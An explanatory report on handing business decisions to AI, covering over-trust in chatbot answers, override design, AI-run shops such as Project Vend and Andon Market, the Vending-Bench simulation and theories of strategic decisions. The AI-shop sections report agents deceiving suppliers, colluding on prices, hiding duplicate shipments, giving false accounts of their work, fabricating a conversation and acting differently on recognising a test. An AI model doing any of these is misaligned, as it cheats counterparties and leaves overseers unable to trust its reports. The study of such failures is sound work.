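Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

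The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. An experienced car-parts buyer might also be harder to mislead than someone facing an unfamiliar puzzle. But the experiment is still a warning to firms that rely on a final human check, because employees who miss an error may feel surer of the result than if they had worked alone.

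### Why adding a person can make results worse

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself automatically, combines results from many experiments with people and AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. In a smaller set of 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did an average of 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Results varied widely around both averages, so neither reliably predicts how a particular firm will do.

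*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis, combined 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time with the AI, but the firm would have done better using the AI alone, which was right 73% of the time.

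The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. People who were worse at a task than the AI also tended to be poor judges of when to trust it. As AI improves, human checks will therefore make more decisions worse, unless the person has information that the AI doesn't. Participants in a typical experiment probably don't have the kind of information that the car-parts buyers got from talking to suppliers, so the averages may understate how well experienced staff would do.

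### How authority affects effort

Getting that information takes some effort, and a buyer may not bother to call a supplier if the software will decide anyway. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority to this problem.

Suppose a firm can choose one new product line from many. The firm's favourite would be worth *B* to the firm and *βb* to its buyer. The buyer's favourite would be worth *b* to her and *αB* to the firm. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, and a higher *α* means the buyer's favourite suits the firm better. Choosing nothing is worth zero, and the other lines are bad enough that neither the firm nor the buyer would pick a line at random.

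The AI finds out which line is which with probability *E*, and then recommends the firm's favourite. The buyer finds out with probability *e*, which depends on how hard she works, and her effort costs her *g*(*e*). If she has the final say, she picks her own favourite when she has found it and otherwise takes the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The expected payoffs are

firm: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

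buyer: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*).

If the AI has the final say, the buyer's choice counts only when the AI has found nothing:

firm: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

buyer: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*).

The buyer works harder until the cost of a little more effort, *g*′(*e*), equals the gain she expects from it. That gain is (1 − *Eβ*)*b* when she decides and (1 − *E*)*b* when the AI does. The first is larger whenever *β* is below 1, so giving the AI authority makes her work less, which Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel".

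Suppose *B* and *b* equal 1, *E* and *β* equal 0.5, and the cost of effort, *g*(*e*), is *e*²/2, so *g*′(*e*) = *e*. The buyer's effort is then 0.75 (1 − 0.25) if she decides and 0.5 (1 − 0.5) if the AI decides.

| | Buyer has the final say | AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's effort | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Firm's payoff if *α* = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| Firm's payoff if *α* = 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.65 |

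When *α* is 0.9, the firm expects 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80 if the buyer decides and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725 if the AI does. The buyer's extra effort gains the firm more than it loses by getting her favourite instead of its own. When *α* is 0.6, her favourite is a much poorer choice for the firm, so the AI should decide. The two arrangements are equally good when *α* is 0.75.

Human authority earns the firm more in this model only because it motivates the buyer. If her effort were 0.75 whoever decided, the firm would earn about 0.84 under AI authority when *α* is 0.9, compared with 0.80 from letting her decide. A firm that could reward her for useful information in some other way would have less reason to give her the final say.

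A better AI can also leave the firm worse off. Without AI, the buyer in this example would work hard enough to be certain of learning about the lines, and the firm would earn 0.90 when *α* is 0.9, more than it earns under either arrangement with an AI that succeeds half the time. The result depends on how strongly the buyer's effort responds, which the example exaggerates. Athey and colleagues show that a firm might even prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, to keep her working. A more sensible way to do this would be to withhold the AI's recommendation, in a random sample of cases, until she has made her own choice.

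The paper's model is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on data. The model also assumes that the AI makes no recommendation when it hasn't found the answer. Real software usually produces a number anyway, and most people in Shaw and Nave's experiment who saw a confident wrong answer accepted it. An employee who stops paying attention may therefore cost a firm more than the model implies. On the other hand, pressure from independent shop owners pulls managers away from what the firm wants, which has much the same effect as a low *α*. In that case, the firm does better in the model by giving the software the final say.

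### Designing the right to override

The evidence supports limiting overrides to specified circumstances. For the car-parts retailers, these would include new products and perhaps a supplier's warning about something the software has no data on. Products that bring in little profit usually aren't worth a buyer's time, so the software's choice can stand.

A firm can also limit what a forecaster enters. Walton College's *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting* describes a method called Human-Guided Learning, in which a forecaster tells the software that a special event is coming and the software estimates how much it will change demand. Based on a laboratory experiment and a field study, *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* reports that this method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast freely.

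Giving people more to adjust can lead them to make more harmful changes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which users made fewer harmful changes to a forecast when they could see its components, but the most when they could adjust those components themselves. Users were most satisfied with the version that showed no components, so staff preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design.

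Staff should record a specific reason for each override, such as "the supplier says dealers are reordering this part" rather than "the forecast looks low," so that the firm can check it and perhaps add it to the software's data. None of these studies tested whether requiring a reason improves decisions by itself. But van Donselaar and colleagues showed that software can learn from overrides even without reasons. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* took a similar approach to pricing, with a model that learned from a salesperson's past prices and applied the same expertise more consistently. Huelden and colleagues report that the model's recommendations raised profit in a field experiment with over 2,000 price quotes.

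The firm also has to score overrides afterwards. When staff change a forecast, it can compare both the original and the changed figure with what customers bought, if the product didn't sell out. But a better forecast doesn't always bring more profit, as Kesavan and colleagues point out. To measure the effect on profit, the firm has to know what would have happened without the override, and the most reliable way to find out is to ignore a few overrides at random.

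A firm needs many overrides to tell whether they raise profit. Suppose overrides of one kind add $5 of profit on average, with a standard deviation of $50. If the firm ignores one in ten for comparison, it needs about 4,400 overrides in total before the gain is twice its standard error. Few buyers will make that many, so a firm will usually have to group overrides by their recorded reason and measure each group's effect on profit across all its staff. It can then let staff override more freely for reasons that raise profit and stop accepting overrides for reasons that don't.

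A firm can acceptably ignore staff overrides at random when the decisions concern car parts, but not when an employee is trying to stop the system from harming a customer. If a guard believes that a facial-recognition match is wrong, the firm should let her act on that belief every time. Profit would be a bad measure of her decision, since the person she protects from a false accusation may never have bought anything.

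## Shops run by AI agents

Since 2025, a few experiments have put an AI agent in charge of a whole shop, not just one kind of decision such as ordering stock, with people as customers and sometimes as staff. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how well AI models perform real-world tasks, has taken part in most of these experiments. Its agents have become better at running an office vending machine, but its first full-size shop hadn't made a profit by August 2026.

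### Project Vend

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, which told the agent to make a profit from popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, searched for products online, emailed wholesalers, set prices and took requests from staff on Slack. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesalers, without the agent's knowledge.

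Claudius lost money, largely because it gave too much away. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, and it took its biggest loss on a large batch of cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed an easy profit when someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have cost $15 online. Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

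Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to poor tools and instructions, and suspected that a model trained as a helpful assistant agrees too readily to requests. Claudius gave discounts as if customers' goodwill were worth a great deal, but nobody at Anthropic had chosen to value it that highly.

On 31 March Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic couldn't say exactly what triggered this. Such failures are harder to prevent with rules than unwise discounts are, because firms are unlikely to foresee them.

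### Better tools and a fixed procedure

Anthropic's December report on the second phase, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much more successful shop. In this phase, Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Claudius's inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. It could compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before placing an order. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. The business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

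One of Anthropic's most effective changes was to require Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering requests. In the first phase, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, customers generally paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. In Herbert Simon's terms, the requirement made a nonprogrammed decision more programmed.

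Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent hadn't improved.

### An AI chief executive

Anthropic also gave Claudius a CEO, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and announced that every financial decision needed its approval.

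Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the CEO still approved about eight in nine of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, refusing more than 100. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those costs the shop the whole price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. A shop that cut its $2 discounts from 100 to 20 a month but tripled its $10 refunds from ten to 30 would see their total cost rise from $300 to $340. Anthropic thought that the business might have started making money in spite of its CEO.

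Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that the CEO shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose that each agent, working alone, would approve a share *q* of the requests that the shop ought to refuse, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their mistakes. The share of bad requests that both approve is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

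If *q* is 20% and the mistakes are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), only 4% of bad requests get past both agents. If *ρ* is 0.75, 16% do, so the supervisor stops just one in five of the bad requests that the shopkeeper would have granted. If *ρ* is 1, it stops none. Two agents that got their eagerness to please from the same training probably make highly correlated mistakes. The CEO also reviewed requests that Claudius already favoured, which are the ones a copy of the same model is most likely to favour too.

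In one case, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. The second agent provided an extra layer of approval, but it contributed no knowledge of the law. The two agents could also encourage each other in nonsense. They sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night, until Anthropic changed their instructions.

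A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic partly credits the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. So agents built on the same model can divide up a shop's work, but a firm that wants to check that work needs something that fails in different ways from the model, such as a cost record, a limit built into the payment tool, or a person.

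Anthropic next invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to try to outwit the agents in the paper's newsroom. The vending agent started with $1,000 and reported to an AI chief executive. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs then moved from vending machines to a shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games, prints and its own branded goods. Luna manages it through security cameras, email, a phone line and Slack, and has hired two full-time workers to look after the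 premises.

By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a report from Bloomberg. Luna calculated that it needed to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. That is roughly $15,000 a month, including $7,500 for rent. Luna had offered the store lead, Felix Johnson, $21 an hour, and he negotiated $24. If both workers earn that for 160 hours a month, their wages come to about $7,700, so rent and wages alone use up the $500 a day. To have that much left after paying for its goods, the shop would need to sell about $1,000 worth a day, assuming a 50% margin.

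KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected to turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In mid-August, four months after the opening, Stan reported that the shop had made sales but no profit.

Luna failed to do some things that most shopkeepers do without being told. A New York Times reporter found empty front windows, no signs on the facade, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, The Star, 2026). Luna did not schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026). It later decided not to staff a busy weekend, and reversed that decision only after the team discussed it. Staffing mistakes can do more harm than surplus candles, which tie up some money but can be sold later, because a shop that doesn't open on a Saturday permanently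 loses that day's sales.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI incidents, lists more serious errors. Its *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) states that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done in the store, watched employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the reporters' visits. It also states that Luna is based on Google models as well as Anthropic's.

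The shop had some successes too. Its T-shirts were selling out in April. Luna arranged consignment deals with vendors and approved a programme of paintings by local artists. Johnson had helped to start the programme because he thought the shop could do with "a little bit of the human touch".

### The dismissal of a worker

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan, drawing on the lab's account, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action on the worker's contract. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up the policy it had written and consider whether the worker still suited the job. Luna recommended dismissal only after these instructions, and people at the lab reviewed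 the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs had more influence over this decision than the headlines implied. It chose when to raise the matter, and it came close to suggesting the answer by asking whether someone with that record was "still a good fit". It was also the worker's legal employer, so Luna never had formal authority to dismiss anyone.

Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) presents the episode as an example of AI agents struggling to act without direct prompts. An audit can easily miss this weakness because an agent that never asks whether to keep a worker leaves no decision to review, whereas an order for too many candles shows up in its records. A firm would need its own list of questions the agent should raise, with a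 date for each, and a person or timer to raise them.

### Eggs in Stockholm

Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In the first week of stocking, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) reports that the baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf visible to customers and named it the "Hall of Shame".

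Mona had to decide what the café should stock, which ordinary ordering software does not do. That decision depended on facts about the kitchen that the staff could see but would probably not have thought to write down.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs uses a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, to compare how well models run a business and track how fast they are improving, which one shop and one café can't show. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it misses more than ten daily payments in a row. The model looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, moves goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds.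 The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

| Model | Average final balance, late September 2026 | Multiple of the $500 start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 |

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was beating the best OpenAI and Google models, and by September GPT-6 Astra was making nearly twice as much. The agents in Project Vend and Andon Market ran on older models than the leaders in this table, so a shop run by one of the newest models might do considerably better than Luna has. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best model's balance. That figure was calculated for a good strategy, and an ordinary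 person might well make much less.

A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its score. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th in November, according to the Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). It recognised the test and recalled from the research paper that each product had a set price elasticity, reference price and base level of sales. When a supplier collapsed or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. Some of these suspicions were correct, since the simulation does contain dishonest suppliers. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in a real shop, so its low rank is hard to interpret.

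Models that score highly can also behave dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The models' instructions were that only their bank balance counted, and they faced no risk of lawsuits. A real firm might be held liable for such conduct, much as Air Canada was for its chatbot's statements.

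Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models compete at the same location. In one contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. An explicit agreement like that would generally be illegal between real competitors, unlike the tacit collusion of Calvano's pricing programs. The three newer models didn't collude in their own contest.

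Claudius lost money by being too kind to customers, while these later models made some of their money by cheating suppliers. Replacing the CEO agent with one from a rival developer might not prevent this, because the three models that deceived suppliers came from three different companies, and the new supervisor might approve of the same deception.

### Real businesses with real losses

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own online businesses and compete to make the most profit, using real money. On 5 December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales in total, and each showed a loss of between $18 and $503. One that sells funeral programmes had made two sales, and another, called Santa Picked Up, had made four.

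New businesses often lose money at first, so these results may change, but they are far from the balances in the simulation. A simulated vending machine already has customers passing by, while an online business has to find customers and persuade them to trust an unfamiliar site. Vending-Bench tests buying and pricing much more than whether anybody wants the product.

### Who decided what

People made several of the largest decisions at Andon Market before Luna started, although Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes his company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers".

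| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The goal of making a profit | Andon Labs |
| The site, the three-year lease and the permits | Andon Labs |
| The $100,000 of capital | Andon Labs |
| Guaranteed pay and legal protections for workers | Andon Labs |
| The shop's concept, brand and opening hours | Luna |
| Stock and prices | Luna |
| Whom to hire, and the first pay offer | Luna |
| Staff schedules | Luna, with corrections from the team |
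| The dismissal | Luna recommended it when asked, and Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out |

Luna still made many of the decisions. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the agent even commissioned a muralist to paint its logo. Luna also made at least one strategic decision, since it chose the shop's concept, which guided what it stocked and charged. But Andon Labs had made the commitment that was hardest to undo. Luna could change stock such as candles at any time, but the three-year lease already tied it to running a shop on that street. At $7,500 a month, the rent comes to $270,000 over the three years, well over twice the budget that Luna controlled.

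In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said that it receives no pay and that Andon Labs owns the whole store. If the business fails, the lab bears the loss and the workers keep their guaranteed wages. Andon Labs says that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgment alone. This protects the staff, but it also prevents the experiment from showing how an agent would treat people whose wages it could cut.

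### Curious customers and hidden help

The customers in these experiments are unusual, which distorts the results in both directions. Anthropic's employees enjoyed tricking Claudius, and the reporters were invited to try. A vending machine in an ordinary office would probably have lost less. Andon Market, by contrast, gets extra visitors because some people want to see a shop run by an AI. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, acknowledged that this curiosity wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. The shop loses money even with free national publicity, and it may struggle more once the novelty fades.

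Andon Labs can also benefit from a shop that loses money, because it makes its money by testing AI models. Its founders told reporters they didn't expect the store to be lucrative. The San Francisco news site SFist described the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). Exploding eggs and live fish also make better news stories than a week of sensible orders, so press reports probably overstate how often the agents make mistakes.

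Human help makes the agents look more independent than they are. People checked Claudius's purchases, stocked its shelves and helped it get out of awkward deals with customers. Andon Labs' employees obtained Luna's permits, worked out how to pay staff for shifts it had cancelled unexpectedly, and reminded it of its attendance policy. A firm that copied the arrangement would have to pay people to do this work, and the published results don't include the cost of their time.

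The most important gap is that Andon Labs has no human-run shop with the same lease, budget and curious visitors for comparison. A new boutique on $7,500 a month might have lost $13,000 in its first weeks under a human manager too.

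## What makes a decision strategic

At Andon Market, the agent's choice of concept looks strategic because it guided other choices, and Andon Labs' lease does because it was expensive and hard to undo. Many firms reserve strategic decisions for their executives, so how they define "strategic" also determines which decisions they would consider giving to AI.

### Common tests

The simplest test is seniority, which counts a decision as strategic if senior executives make it. This test can't help a firm choose which decisions its executives should keep, because it only identifies the ones they make now. It is also inaccurate. Van den Steen (2013) points out in *A Formal Theory of Strategy* that many of a chief executive's choices are not considered strategic, and that chief executives don't always develop their firm's strategy.

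A long time horizon does not by itself make a decision strategic either. A supermarket that signs a ten-year contract for lift maintenance has made a long-term decision, but few of its other choices depend on who repairs the lifts.

Other definitions rely on how much is at stake. In 1976 Henry Mintzberg and two colleagues defined strategic decisions as important ones, judged by the actions a firm takes, the resources it commits and the precedents it sets. John-Mariadoss (2023), in the textbook chapter *Defining Strategic Decisions*, objects that importance is subjective unless it is defined. Money would be a more objective measure, but a decision can involve large sums without being strategic. Van den Steen's example is an airline that fixes its fuel costs in advance. The contracts can have a huge effect on profit, but they don't determine which customers the airline should target. They follow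 from its other plans, which determine how much cash it will need.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, sorted decisions by how easily the company could undo them. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) quotes his description of "Type 1" decisions, which are consequential and nearly or completely irreversible, like one-way doors. In a later letter to shareholders, Amazon wrote that people can make reversible, or two-way-door, decisions "quickly and locally". Reversibility is a sensible guide to how much care a decision needs, but irreversibility alone can't make a decision strategic. For example, a shop can't undo throwing away a crate of strawberries, but that isn't a strategic decision.

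A decision is ambiguous when the data don't settle the answer, which is close to what Herbert Simon meant by a nonprogrammed decision. Ambiguity has a similar weakness as a test of whether a decision is strategic, because the choice between two photographs for a poster may be highly ambiguous and hardly matter. The remaining test is how much a decision influences the firm's other choices, which Van den Steen has developed in the most detail.

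### Choices that guide other choices

When people complain that an organisation lacks a strategy, Van den Steen of Harvard Business School thinks they usually mean that its actions made sense individually but not together. In the 2017 version of *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, he defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide (or force) other choices". A decision is more strategic the more likely it is to belong to that set.

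His model describes a project that depends on many choices, with a different person responsible for each. The project's revenue is

Π = Σ *α*ₖ*I*ₖ + Σ *γ*ₖₗ*I*ₖₗ.

The left-hand sum covers getting each choice right. *I*ₖ is 1 if choice *k* suits the firm's circumstances and 0 if it doesn't, and *α*ₖ is the value of getting it right. The right-hand sum covers making choices fit together. *I*ₖₗ is 1 if choices *k* and *l* match and 0 if they don't, and *γ*ₖₗ is the value of the match. People know what would be best for their own choice and how it should fit with related ones, but they can't see what their colleagues will choose. A strategist can investigate some of the choices beforehand and announce them to everybody. (Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, uses the same model to ask what would happen if AI took the strategist's role.)

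Suppose a grocery chain must choose its positioning (what kind of shop to be), its staffing and its refund policy. The positioning interacts with both staffing and refunds, which don't interact with each other. Each choice adds $1 million a year if it is right on its own. Staffing that matches the positioning adds another $2 million, and so does a refund policy that matches it. A different manager makes each choice, and all three want the chain to earn as much as possible.

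If head office announces nothing, the managers in charge of positioning, staffing and refunds each do what looks best locally. The chain might then advertise full service while employing few staff and refusing most refunds. If head office announces the positioning, the other two managers each give up $1 million to gain $2 million by matching it. If it announces the refund policy instead, the positioning manager matches that, but the staffing manager still can't tell what the positioning will be, so she does what looks best locally.

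| Head office announces | Choices right on their own | Matches | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | $3 million |
| The refund policy | 2 | 1 | $4 million |
| The positioning | 1 | 2 | $5 million |

Positioning is the more strategic choice because announcing it secures two matches, while announcing the refund policy secures only one. Also announcing the staffing would add nothing, because the staffing manager would match the positioning anyway. A strategy can therefore be very short. In one of Van den Steen's examples, with 1,000 choices that all interact, the strategist usually needs to announce only six or seven, or just one if everybody shares the firm's objective.

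The value of a strategy depends on how much the matches are worth. If each were worth only $500,000, managers who followed the positioning would reduce revenue from $3 million to $2 million, and the chain would do better without a strategy. If matches are valuable enough, even a strategy chosen blindly can help. If head office picks the wrong positioning, the chain still earns $4 million from the two matches, provided the managers believe head office will stick to its choice.

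An announcement also has to tell people something they didn't expect. Van den Steen argues that "maximize shareholder value" usually isn't a strategic choice, because employees would have assumed it anyway. By that standard, Andon Labs' instruction to make a profit was less strategic than its agent's choice of what kind of shop to open. A decision not to do something attractive, such as a grocer's refusal to sell online, can be very strategic because employees wouldn't have guessed it.

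### Irreversible decisions

The strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat argued in 1991 that irreversibility makes strategy valuable and that firms should treat irreversible choices as the strategic ones. Van den Steen agrees that irreversibility makes strategy more valuable. When managers can't easily change their choices after seeing what their colleagues have done, they have to match in advance, so an announcement is worth more. But he doesn't agree that irreversible choices are the strategic ones, because being hard to undo doesn't by itself make a choice a better guide to other choices.

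Van den Steen takes an example from Ghemawat's work. Around 1985, the American brewer Coors had to decide whether to build a large brewery on the East Coast, which only made sense if it was going to sell beer nationally. Building the brewery was the irreversible decision, but the strategic decision was whether to sell nationally or regionally, because that should have guided whether to build. The brewery's permanence made it more important to choose the market first. An irreversible decision thus makes the decisions it interacts with more strategic. He also constructs a case in which making a choice irreversible makes that choice less strategic, because the firm then does better to announce a different choice that guides it.

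At Andon Market, Andon Labs made the irreversible decision first by leasing the premises, so the agent had to find a concept to suit them. A retailer that followed Van den Steen's reasoning would decide what kind of shop to open and then look for a street with the right customers.

In Van den Steen's model, a decision is more strategic if it persists. Managers won't hire for a full-service shop if they expect head office to reverse that decision soon. A choice can persist because the market is stable or the firm's leaders believe strongly in it, even if it would be easy to change. He finds such persistence better than a binding commitment, which may force the firm to keep a mismatch it could otherwise have fixed.

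The theory is harder to apply than the example suggests. It assumes that people know how much each match is worth, but a real grocer could only guess at the $2 million. Two executives with different guesses could reasonably disagree about which decision is strategic. The model also barely covers how a firm revises its strategy as it learns.

### Three kinds of interdependence

Michael Leiblein, Jeffrey Reuer and Todd Zenger propose a broader test in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (2018). They look at whether a decision is interdependent with the firm's other current decisions, with the decisions of other businesses or people, and with the firm's decisions over time. In their *Special Issue Introduction* of the same year, they write that a strategic decision should have at least one of these characteristics and ideally more.

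In John-Mariadoss's retail examples, Walmart's barcode scanners gave it an advantage because it also invested in information systems, logistics and supplier relations, and a decision by the home-improvement chain Home Depot can affect what its rival Lowe's does. John-Mariadoss also claims that strategic decisions must involve irreversible commitments, because they guide future choices. Van den Steen's model doesn't support that inference, since a choice can guide later ones without being hard to undo.

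A firm can apply these tests before it knows how a decision will turn out. In *When are global decisions strategic?*, Leiblein, Reuer and colleagues (2022) criticise calling decisions strategic merely because of their effect on performance. A test that works only in hindsight would be no use for delegation, because the firm has to choose who will make a decision before it is made.

Interdependence also makes decisions harder to evaluate. Leiblein and colleagues cite a study of the steel industry in which flexible job assignments, cross-training and incentive pay raised productivity more together than separately. A mill that tried only incentive pay could easily have concluded that it had little effect. A retailer can test two coffee prices on thousands of customers, but it can't open 1,024 kinds of shop to test every combination of ten yes-or-no choices.

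The two theories disagree about decisions that depend on other decisions but don't guide them. Coors's brewery decision depended on where the company would sell, could affect what rival brewers did and would limit the company's choices for years, so it meets all three of Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger's criteria. Van den Steen would leave it out of the strategy because it should follow from the choice of market. His test is better for working out what to announce to the rest of the firm, while the broader criteria are better for finding decisions that somebody should consider together, such as the brewery.

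### Ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from the MIT research centre CISR, proposes a matrix for dividing decisions between people and AI, which neither of the theories above was designed to do. The matrix classifies decisions by ambiguity (how clearly data determine the answer) and risk (the consequences of a mistake and how hard it is to reverse). Most of the paper's examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

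| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example from One NZ | Recommended approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting groups of customers for a marketing campaign | Automate, with a person monitoring patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Letting an AI agent upgrade a customer's plan | Automate within limits, with people handling exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Generating ideas and content for campaigns | Let staff experiment with AI |
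| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People lead, with AI analysing the options |

The matrix separates decisions that are merely consequential from those with no clear answer, but it leaves out whether a decision guides other decisions. One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use this rule to choose which customer interactions to automate. The rule is a good candidate for a strategic choice under Van den Steen's definition, although the matrix includes it only as a constraint on consequential decisions.

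A decision can also change category when AI takes on more of it. One NZ's marketing teams are developing campaigns that AI agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR describes this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions because the risk is higher, but the campaigns may not influence the rest of the company any more than before. The matrix is therefore better at showing where mistakes could harm the company than which decisions shape its direction.

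The researchers based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecoms, financial services, manufacturing and law. Executives are a good source on how their firms divide decisions, but the interviews can't show whether firms that follow the matrix get better results. One NZ approved some of the material about itself, so its failures may be missing from the examples.

### Power cuts at One NZ

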